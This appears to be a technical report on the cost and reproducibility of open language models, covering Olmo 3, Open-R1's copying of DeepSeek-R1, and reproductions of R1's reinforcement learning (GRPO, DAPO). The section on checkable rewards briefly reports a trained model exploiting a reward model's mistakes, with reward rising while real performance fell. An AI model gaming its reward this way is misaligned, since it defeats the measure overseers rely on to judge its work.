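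Olmo 3 uses AI-generated text more widely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes synthetic "thinking traces", long worked solutions that the model learns to write before it answers. Some appear in mid-training, and many more in the first stage of post-training. Training on such text is a form of distillation if a stronger model wrote it. A team following the public OLMo recipes in a world without other capable models would have to replace this text.

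### What Olmo 3 cost

AI2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues kept most of OLMo 2's design and settings and put their effort into the data, longer texts and reasoning. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the final tests of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. AI2 had set aside a cluster of 1,024 H100s for the project, which gives

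56 × 24 × 1,024 ≈ 1.38 million GPU-hours

or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. This is a fuller count than most developers give, because it includes crashes, tests and the stages after pretraining.

The main pretraining phase used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35, or about 977,000 GPU-hours. At full speed each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second, so 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken

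5.5 × 10¹² / (1,960 × 3,600) ≈ 779,000 GPU-hours

The cluster therefore did about 80% of the work it could have done, compared with 54% to 61% for OPT-175B and about 90% for BLOOM. AI2 already had software that tests each machine with a small calculation before a job starts and shuts out the ones that fail, so better tools don't remove all such losses. Unstable machines also stretched one of the later training stages over several days and wasted at least one of the five days AI2 spent on reinforcement learning.

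Ettinger and colleagues spent most of the nine days after pretraining on repeated trials. They trained on the worked solutions with four different learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and chose the best result. They explain that theory gives less guidance here than in pretraining, so they had to search again for each base model. After the release, they continued the best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 more GPU-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

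The $2.75 million doesn't include the experiments used to develop the training recipe. The team ran these on models with at most 7 billion parameters, then quickly applied the recipe to the large model. Ettinger and colleagues don't say how much the experiments cost. In earlier projects that reported or estimated the cost of such work, it made up between a third and almost two-thirds of the total.

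### How close Olmo 3 came

Ettinger and colleagues tested their base model against other fully open models and some open-weight ones. Marin is a project at Stanford, Apertus is a Swiss model, and K2-V2 comes from the Institute of Foundation Models. The scores are averages over groups of tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other, multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
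| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 53.9 | 20.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 79.1 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 80.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 81.6 |

The fully open models score similarly on general knowledge but differ widely in mathematics, where 33 points separate the best from the worst. Apertus is designed for many languages, so English tests probably undervalue it, as they did BLOOM. AI2's Olmo 3 improved on OLMo 2 mainly in code and mathematics, and not at all on science questions. The K2-V2 results come from a version that its makers uploaded in January 2026, after Olmo 3 was released.

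Ettinger and colleagues mainly compared their finished reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think, with Qwen 3 32B. Olmo averaged 75.9 over 16 tests and Qwen 75.1, although AI2 used only about a sixth as many training tokens. Olmo's lead comes from IFBench, a test of how precisely a model follows instructions, on which it scored 68.1 and Qwen 37.3. Without IFBench, Qwen's average is about a point higher than Olmo's, and Qwen scored higher on nine of the 16 tests. Its largest lead was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it scored 67.3 and Olmo 57.5.

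AI2 also set some tests aside for both generations and did not run them until the models were finished. A team that checks the same tests throughout development may come to favour choices that help on those tests in particular. The following figures, calculated from the two papers, show how many points AI2's base models were ahead (+) or behind (−):

| Comparison | Tests used in development | Tests set aside |
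|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B | +2.3 | −7.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Qwen 2.5 32B | −2.3 | −11.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | −0.9 | −1.1 |

The paper gives two scores for one of the OLMo 2 tests, and the table uses the one consistent with the published average. Using the other score would narrow the two OLMo 2 gaps by 0.9 points.

AI2's models did worse on the held-out tests in all four comparisons, but for Olmo 3 and Llama the difference is negligible. If AI2 had over-adjusted its models, the gap with Llama would have widened too, so Qwen's large advantage probably has another cause. The held-out tests lean towards mathematics, exams and code, in which Qwen is strong. Walsh and colleagues also point out that other developers may have used these tests while building their models. Either way, whether a fully open model has caught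 up with Qwen depends a good deal on the choice of tests.

In March 2026, AI2 released Olmo Hybrid (AI2, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some attention layers with layers that process text in sequence and keep a running summary. In controlled comparisons, it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. In October, AI2 published Olmo-core 3, a redesigned training codebase for large mixture-of-experts models. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were not models of this type, and the new codebase would let other teams building one start from tested code.

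### Other runs with public records

Most published loss curves leave out the discarded parts of a run, but *K2-V2* (2025) reports both the successful run and the branches that the team abandoned after a divergence. Nearly all the loss spikes, including those that a restart had erased from the final curve, fell in the first 40% of training.

The next models did not follow that pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same detection method to every run of a newer family, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters. The method flags any loss value that is unusually far above the median of the preceding 1% of the run. In these runs, spikes continued until late in training. A team that had read only the first record might have stopped watching closely too soon.

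Argonne National Laboratory in the US has published notes on AuroraGPT, a series of models it is training on its Aurora supercomputer. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that by August 2026 two runs with 2 billion parameters had finished, the longer one after 7.77 trillion tokens. Two runs of a 20-billion-parameter model had reached 13% and 3% of their planned length. An 80-billion-parameter model had failed after 14 steps.

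The 80-billion-parameter model used BF16, the number format that BigScience had adopted to avoid instability. Foreman's team tried three optimizers, and the runs broke down at steps 5, 9 and 14. Each time the gradient became infinite while the loss still looked normal. The last attempt alone used about 6,100 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine running for one hour). Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a common rule, made the problem worse.

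Foreman blames BF16 at the model's layer width of 9,216 rather than badly chosen settings. Three optimizers failed similarly, which does suggest a common cause, but width and BF16 can't be a sufficient explanation, because BLOOM was 14,336 wide and trained in BF16 with almost no trouble. Foreman's recommended remedy, a long warm-up and gradient clipping, is itself a change of settings. The next team evidently couldn't learn everything it needed from BLOOM's success in BF16.

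Much of the remaining work at Argonne concerned problems with the computing system that a description of the model's architecture and data would not have helped solve. In May 2026, a run stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. After 30 minutes, a monitoring program ended the job, replaced one machine, which may or may not have been at fault, and successfully restarted training. Saving the 20-billion-parameter model paused training for about 24 seconds each time. The first attempt to save it in the background crashed the job because the copying competed with training for the same network.

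### Have outsiders rerun a fully open model?

In the closest case to a replication, two academic researchers retrained the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025, *Train Once, Answer All*). They used AI2's data in the original order and, for the first 90,000 of their 100,000 steps, AI2's learning-rate schedule. But they wanted to study what the model would learn or memorize from particular texts, so they replaced 1.8% of the data with material for ten experiments, such as descriptions of fictional people and answers to test questions.

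The retrained model matched AI2's very closely. Their training losses rose and fell at the same points, as some batches of text were slightly harder than others. Their losses on separate text were almost indistinguishable. On 10,000 test questions unrelated to the experiments, AI2's model got 55.51% right and the retrained model got 55.15%. The standard error of a score on that many questions is about half a percentage point, so the difference may be due to chance.

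This is good evidence that AI2's release is complete enough for outsiders to repeat the early part of pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk's run was not an exact repeat, because it used altered text and a shorter schedule. They trained on 210 billion tokens, about 5% of what AI2 used for the original, and did not repeat mid-training or the later stages. By the 6ND rule, their run took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the number used to train OLMo 2 32B. The run could not have revealed problems that appear only in large models or late in training.

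An exact rerun also requires the same software, even in details that seem irrelevant. AI2's two implementations of the z-loss penalty used the same formula but produced different training curves. Foreman's team adapts a public training library and merged in new versions of it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team trains for 50 steps and checks that the loss, gradient norm and memory use match the previous results exactly. AI2 stores each job with the software it ran on, so its researchers can repeat experiments months later.

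AI2 has released the exact tokens it used to train the Olmo 3 base models, so a rerun would not face problems like the books now missing from the Pile or the datasets now restricted in BLOOM's training collection. The main obstacle is the price, because repeating the main pretraining phase of the 32-billion-parameter model would take nearly a million GPU-hours, or about $2 million at AI2's rate. It would also produce a model that anyone can already download.

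## Open-R1 and copying DeepSeek-R1 through its outputs

Copying DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, costs far less than rerunning the training of a model like Olmo 3. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or code, but it published the weights, so anyone with enough GPUs could use R1 to solve problems and train a smaller model on its solutions.

About a week after R1's release, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had withheld. By late May the project had a small model that scored about as well as DeepSeek's small copy of R1. It has not announced a replication of R1 itself.

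### Three models to replicate

DeepSeek published R1, a related model called R1-Zero, several smaller models and a technical report on 20 January. R1's licence lets others train models on its outputs (Interconnects, *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*). But DeepSeek only outlined its training recipe and released none of the datasets, according to Meyer (2025) in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*. Zhang, Deng and colleagues' (2025) survey of replication attempts, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, adds that DeepSeek left out the training settings for the smaller models and the exact method of producing their data. DeepSeek has since disclosed more about its reinforcement learning.

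Replicating each kind of model would take different work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made them:

- R1-Zero is DeepSeek's pretrained model V3-Base after reinforcement learning alone. It attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program rewarded correct answers. A replication needs a strong pretrained model, many problems with checkable answers and a system for large-scale reinforcement learning.
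- R1 also started from V3-Base, but DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning, further training on selected examples and a second round of reinforcement learning followed. This is the longest recipe of the three.
- The distilled models are six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, including 600,000 of R1's solutions to reasoning problems. A replication needs only R1's outputs and ordinary training code.

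Only a rebuild of R1-Zero or R1 would show that a team can recover DeepSeek's method for teaching a model to reason.

### The plan and the first week

Hugging Face planned to replicate the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole path from a pretrained model to a finished reasoning model. Some readers mistook the launch post, *Open-R1*, for a claim of success, and its author explained in a reply that it only introduced the project. On 4 February, the Hugging Face researcher Lewis Tunstall told Meyer that a first demonstration of the complete post-training method would follow "in a few weeks".

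In its first week, the team added GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm, to a public training library. It also had to learn how to run R1 efficiently, because it needed hundreds of thousands of solutions. R1 fits on 16 H100s, but Hugging Face found that this setup could handle only eight requests at once. GPUs store intermediate results for every token as a model generates text, and R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens in one public dataset, so the memory soon filled up. With 32 H100s, the team could run 32 requests at once.

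Open-R1 at first waited for a whole batch of problems to finish before sending the next, so a few long answers left many GPUs idle. It then switched to sending a new problem whenever an old one finished, which kept the GPUs busier.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's scores

Before building its own models, the team tested DeepSeek's distilled ones to check that its test procedure gave similar scores.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) lists scores for all six models on four tests, and they are close to DeepSeek's. Averaged over the models, the scores differ by 0.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1.1 on GPQA and by 1.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The average difference rises to 2.4 points on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition with only 30 problems. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Hugging Face measured 63.0 on AIME and DeepSeek reported 70.0.

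That seven-point gap is hard to interpret because DeepSeek did not report how many answers per problem it used for each test. These models produce different answers each time, so testers average over several attempts, and DeepSeek said only that it took between 4 and 64. The standard error from this sampling is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the total number of answers across all problems. At a score of about 67%, that limit is 1.1 points with 64 answers per problem and 4.3 points with four. Hugging Face used 64. If DeepSeek used four, the gap could easily be chance, but if it also used 64, the two test procedures must have differed in some other way.

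AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model show how much results can depend on who runs the test. DeepSeek reported 55.5. Hugging Face measured 43.3 in February and 50.8 later, while *OpenThinker 7B*, from another open project, Open Thoughts, reports 60 for the same model. The February score is exactly 13 correct answers out of 30, so Hugging Face probably let the model try each problem only once.

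### Eight hundred thousand solutions

On 10 February the team released OpenR1-Math-220k, a replacement for part of the training data that DeepSeek had withheld. Hugging Face had asked R1 for two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems from a public collection, using 512 H100s. Each GPU averaged 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a change of software. The 800,000 solutions therefore took between

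800,000 / 25 = 32,000 and 800,000 / 15 ≈ 53,000 GPU-hours

or about $64,000 to $107,000 at the $2 an hour that AI2 assumed for Olmo 3.

A program then compared R1's final answers with the reference answers and found at least one correct solution for 55% of the problems. Some reference answers were missing or in a form the program could not read, so the team had Llama 3.3 70B judge some of the rejected solutions, which recovered another 28,000 problems. The published set has about 220,000 problems. Training on 94,000 of them worked better than training on the other 131,000, probably because many of the 131,000 were easier.

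Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the better selection and compared it with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size:

| Test | Hugging Face's model, February | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 40 | 40 |

Three weeks after R1's release, the team wrote that its model matched DeepSeek's. The results are consistent with that claim but too imprecise to establish it. On AIME 2024, the team's model answered 11 problems correctly and DeepSeek's answered 13. Only the first 15 problems of AIME 2025 were public at the time, so the tie on that test probably means six correct answers each. Hugging Face also didn't follow DeepSeek's recipe exactly. It started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek started from the version that had only been pretrained.

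### Settings found while copying R1's programming

In March the team turned to programming. It collected more than 10,000 problems from Codeforces, a contest website, and nearly 100,000 solutions by R1. The resulting OlympicCoder models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Because DeepSeek had not published its settings for this kind of training, Hugging Face had to find its own by experiment.

The team was most surprised by the effect of packing, a common technique that joins training examples into blocks of equal length to avoid wasting computation. R1's solutions are so long that a block often ended in the middle of one, which could separate a question from its answer. The model trained with packing could barely solve any LiveCodeBench problems, while the one trained without it improved steadily. Zhang, Deng and colleagues report that replication teams usually use packing, so the damage may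 depend on the data. Hugging Face suspected that its test exaggerated the effect because the training solutions were all in C++ and the test used Python.

Doubling the learning rate from the Hugging Face team's usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ added almost 10 points on LiveCodeBench. The team also found that its model reasoned at length about programming problems but answered everyday questions without reasoning, as the original Qwen model would have. It reasoned consistently only if the software started each answer with the marker that opens a reasoning passage. DeepSeek's distilled models come set up to do this, and the team guessed that DeepSeek had run into the same problem.

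One machine with eight H100s was enough to train the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on examples longer than about 20,000 tokens, even with 16 machines. An 8-bit optimizer raised the limit to 22,528 tokens, which still cut off 9% of the solutions.

The team also learned that it could not fully trust its checks on R1's programs, because Codeforces publishes only the shorter test cases. R1's solutions to seven problems had passed all the public tests, but every one failed the full set when the team submitted them. In a separate experiment on mathematics, wrong solutions in the training data did less harm than expected. A model trained on unfiltered solutions scored 61% on MATH-500 after 40 steps, compared with 72% for one trained on strictly checked solutions, but the gap shrank as training continued.

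OlympicCoder-32B outscored R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with a limit of 50 submissions per problem. A copy can thus do better than its original in a narrow field. The team had trained OlympicCoder-32B specifically on programming contests, so the result doesn't show that it matches R1 in general.

### Step one, and no announced step two

On 26 May, Hugging Face declared the first step complete. It released 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, programming and science, along with OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on them. This time it started from the same pretrained Qwen model as DeepSeek, after extending the length of text the model could handle. It averaged 4 to 64 answers per problem, depending on the test:

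| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| Average | 58.5 | 58.7 |

The average scores are practically equal, but the deficit of 4.5 points on MATH-500 is probably too large to be chance. The true gap may be larger, because Zhang, Deng and colleagues report that several public training sets, including Open-R1's February dataset, contained some MATH-500 problems. If any remained in the May data, they would have helped Hugging Face's model.

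According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, the team took its method for choosing the mixture of subjects from the report on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model. It optimized the data for each subject separately and then combined the results. The team also tried three values for the setting that extends the text length and found no significant difference between them.

The project took four months to reach this point. Its code lists 44 contributors, but Ecosyste.ms' *Fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* shows that two people, Tunstall and Edward Beeching, made about half of 190 recorded changes. These figures don't measure hours worked. Hugging Face hasn't published the total computing time, and the February estimate of 32,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours covers only one part of the project.

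Hugging Face had written in March that it had the main pieces to complete steps one and two. It planned to apply GRPO to models with 32 billion parameters to produce its own versions of R1-Zero. Some work followed, since Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) lists a collection called "Open R1-Zero Math" among the project's releases. But a May 2026 copy of the project page still calls Open-R1 a work in progress, and its latest news is the completion of step one a year earlier. The page reports no complete demonstration of the kind Tunstall had expected within weeks.

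Work on the code had apparently stopped by then. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed 328 open issues and a last change seven months earlier. Hugging Face gave no reason, so the halt is weak evidence that steps two and three were too difficult. The team may have lost interest as newer models appeared and other groups replicated parts of R1's reinforcement learning.

### How little data a copy needs

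Many other groups copied R1's reasoning in early 2025, some with far less data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues collected the scores that the groups had published. The models below all started from versions of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters:

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 |
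| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 90.6 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | 73.0 | not given |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 | 93.0 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 94.4 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Models trained on the two smallest datasets scored within 16 points of DeepSeek's on AIME, or about five problems out of 30. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's score with less than a tenth of the data. Scores on MATH-500 differ little between projects, and even LIMO, with 817 examples, reached about 95%. The groups did not all use the same test procedure, so differences of a few points mean little.

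Small datasets can still take a lot of work to select. The s1K-1.1 dataset started with 59,000 questions, and LIMO started with tens of millions. Light-R1 started with a million problems and discarded those that a small reasoning model usually solved. For the final 3,600 examples, it sought problems that DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model often got wrong, so it used DeepSeek's models to choose the problems as well as to solve them.

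The starting model also affects how well the copying works. The 7-billion-parameter models from OpenThoughts and Bespoke-Stratos scored 31.3 and 20.0 on AIME, far below the 55.5 that DeepSeek reported at that size. DeepSeek started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, while the other two groups used the general version. Another project, Synthetic-1, trained the general version on 894,000 examples and still scored 30.0.

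The advertised costs cover only part of the work. Sky-T1, an early attempt to imitate OpenAI's reasoning model o1, cost less than $450 to train on 17,000 examples. Open Thoughts trained OpenThinker-7B for 20 hours on 32 H100s, which is 640 GPU-hours, or about $1,300 at $2 an hour. At Hugging Face's speeds, having R1 write the 114,000 solutions in the training data would have taken 4,600 to 7,600 GPU-hours, not counting any discarded solutions. Producing the data can therefore cost roughly ten times as much as training on it, and neither figure includes the cost of developing R1.

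### Why a copy is weak evidence about rebuilding

The cost is low mainly because other companies had already done most of the training. OpenThinker-7B went through its 114,000 examples three times, which at 6,000 tokens each is about 2.1 billion tokens. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion, more than 8,000 times as many. LIMO suggests that a few hundred examples are enough because a pretrained model already has the necessary knowledge and only needs to learn how to apply it. If so, these projects show how easily a team can bring out an ability in a capable model, but not how to create such a model.

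The projects are also less independent than one would expect from their number. In the survey's comparison of training data, all seven other groups that set out to copy R1 used solutions written by R1, and several took their problems from the same public collection. LIMO, whose aim was somewhat different, also used R1, along with other models and human experts. Some groups needed additional models to check the results. Bespoke-Stratos kept only 25% of R1's mathematics solutions when a simple program compared the answers, but 73% when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged them.

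R1 may itself have been trained on outputs from another company's model. Meyer reports OpenAI's unproven allegation that DeepSeek used outputs from o1, a practice OpenAI's terms prohibit. If the allegation is true, R1 is weaker evidence that a team can build a reasoning model without access to an existing one.

Distillation could not restore a lost model if there were no capable substitute to supply the training outputs. A team with DeepSeek's paper but without R1 or its outputs could not carry out even the first step of Hugging Face's plan. It would have to create the reasoning ability through reinforcement learning or find another source of worked solutions. That source would have to be either people who can write out their reasoning or a model that can already reason, such as Google's Gemini, which supplied the solutions for the first version of s1's dataset.

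Such a loss is unlikely for R1 because anyone can download its weights. Even without R1, a team could use the published solutions to train another copy like OpenR1-Distill-7B, but it could not get solutions to new problems from R1 or explanations of steps that the saved solutions skip. Copying a model behind a paid interface is riskier, since the owner can withdraw access before outsiders have collected enough answers.

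## Reproducing DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning

To reproduce DeepSeek's method, a team has to train a model to reason by trial and error rather than by copying R1's solutions. DeepSeek did this with its full-size base model to produce R1-Zero. It also tried the method on a smaller model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which then scored 47% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reached 50% starting from the same Qwen model. No team appears to have published a reproduction of R1-Zero or R1 that starts from DeepSeek's own base model.

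### Checkable rewards and GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. Chatbot developers often get this score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

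Mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid this, because a simple program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it can run the model's code on test cases. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check this way. For R1-Zero, it added an equally weighted reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer in a set format.

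DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes to the model. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict from a half-written answer how well it will score. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it and compares several answers to the same question instead. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

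Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek's models wrote 16 answers to each question. If four are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. Each right answer counts three times as much as a wrong one because right answers are rarer. If 12 of the 16 are right, each wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one.

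The program makes several updates from the same batch of answers. To keep it from changing the model too much on old evidence, GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If ρ is the ratio of the two, the token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. The usual ε is 0.2. If a token in a right answer rises from 30% to 39%, ρ is 1.3, but the formula counts it as 1.2, so raising the token further brings no benefit. In a wrong answer, a token stops counting once ρ falls below 0.8.

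GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

### Plain GRPO stopped at 30

The ByteDance team published its results on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's first GRPO run from Qwen 2.5 reached 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details, and cited work by seven other groups that had met similar difficulties. One of these works was Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open attempt to train a base model directly with reinforcement learning.

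The contribution list for ByteDance's project, DAPO, names 37 people. Eighteen worked on infrastructure and only six on the algorithm, with one person in both groups. The team used verl, a public library for reinforcement learning. Five of the nine people who wrote the verl paper were on the DAPO team, so, like Meta's OPT engineers, the team was building on its own earlier work.

DAPO trained its model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, some of which a language model had rewritten to have whole-number answers, because an automatic checker can misread an answer such as 11 − 2√6. In that example, the rewritten question gives the form of the original answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The rewriting also made the training problems more like those in the test, AIME, where answers are whole numbers.

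The team then added its changes one after another:

| Version | AIME 2024, % | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Use only questions with mixed results | 50 | 8 |

Yu and colleagues count these as four techniques, because the first and third both deal with answers that are too long.

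### What each change did

A training program has to stop an answer at some maximum length. By default, the team's program counted a cut-off answer as a failure even if the reasoning up to that point was sound, which gave the model misleading feedback. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update made training much steadier and raised the score by six points.

The team later replaced the sudden cut-off with a gradual penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens received no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose linearly to 1 at the maximum of 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens lost 0.5. Together, the two changes for long answers added nine points.

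Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to keep the model's answers varied. In the early runs, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell quickly, and its answers to a question became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. They traced this to the way the limit treats rare tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in one round of updates. For a token at 90%, the limit is 108%, so it has no effect. Training can therefore easily reinforce steps the model already favors, but it is slow to reinforce an unusual step that happened to work.

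They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. The difference compounds over repeated rounds. A token whose probability rises by the maximum in every round needs 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50% at the old limit and 16 at the new one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the same diagnosis, as its title indicates.

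The change in token weights affects how GRPO averages across answers. If a group contains one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000, plain GRPO gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer. Very long answers often contained gibberish or repetition, which this weighting did little to discourage. The team's version gives all 10,000 tokens the same weight. The change gained only one point, but the team kept it because training became more stable.

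The largest single gain, eight points, came from discarding questions whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong. Every advantage is zero for such a question, so the model learns nothing from it. These questions become more common as the model improves. A model that solves a question 95% of the time will get all 16 answers right in 44% of groups, and at 99% this rises to 85%. The effective batch therefore shrinks during training. To prevent this, the team kept generating answers until it had a full batch of questions with both right and wrong answers. It had to generate more text for each update, but needed fewer updates.

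Yu and colleagues measured each gain on top of the earlier changes, so the gains are not independent measures of each technique's value, and a different order might have divided the 20 points differently. They also warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in this kind of training, but they give only one score for each version.

### The length bias

R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the way GRPO averages over tokens might have caused part of the growth.

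GRPO divides an answer's total contribution by its length. In the example with four right answers out of 16, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is −0.00058 per token, but over 10,000 tokens it is −0.000058. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and reinforces short right answers more. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and found in its experiments that training on wrong answers contributed significantly to it.

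Liu and colleagues identified a second bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If the model solves a question once in 16 attempts, GRPO gives that question about 48% as much total weight as one it solves half the time. Without the division, the figure would be 23%. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both biases.

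The length bias predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in several public implementations of PPO, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero, another early reproduction. The usual PPO formula does not divide by answer length, but programmers had added that step. Teams that reused this code therefore used a version of PPO that differed from the published method.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO because right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single update. It found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected algorithm and found the same trends. ByteDance's one-point gain from averaging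 differently also suggests a modest effect on scores, although that change does not fully match Dr. GRPO.

Later work on a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, complicates the advice further. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and Ant Group first trained the model without dividing by answer length, because a base model writes short answers and they wanted longer ones. The answers then became so long and repetitive that training risked collapse. In the next stage, they restored the division that ByteDance had removed.

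Both choices may have been right for the model concerned. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* points out that the bias pushes a model that is mostly wrong towards longer answers and one that is mostly right towards shorter ones. Tang's team restored the division after its model had become good at reasoning, when the bias would tend to shorten answers.

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a ratio of the probabilities of whole answers and includes no division by length. Outsiders can't tell from it how DeepSeek's code weighted individual tokens.

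### DeepSeek's settings as an answer key

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek also expanded the preprint, which now gives many of the settings that other teams had to choose for themselves. These are the settings for the two runs from Qwen 2.5:

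| Setting | DAPO | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Maximum answer length, tokens | 20,480 | 32,768 |
| KL penalty | none | 0.001 |
| Training subjects | mathematics | mathematics, code, science |
| AIME 2024, % | 50 | 47 |

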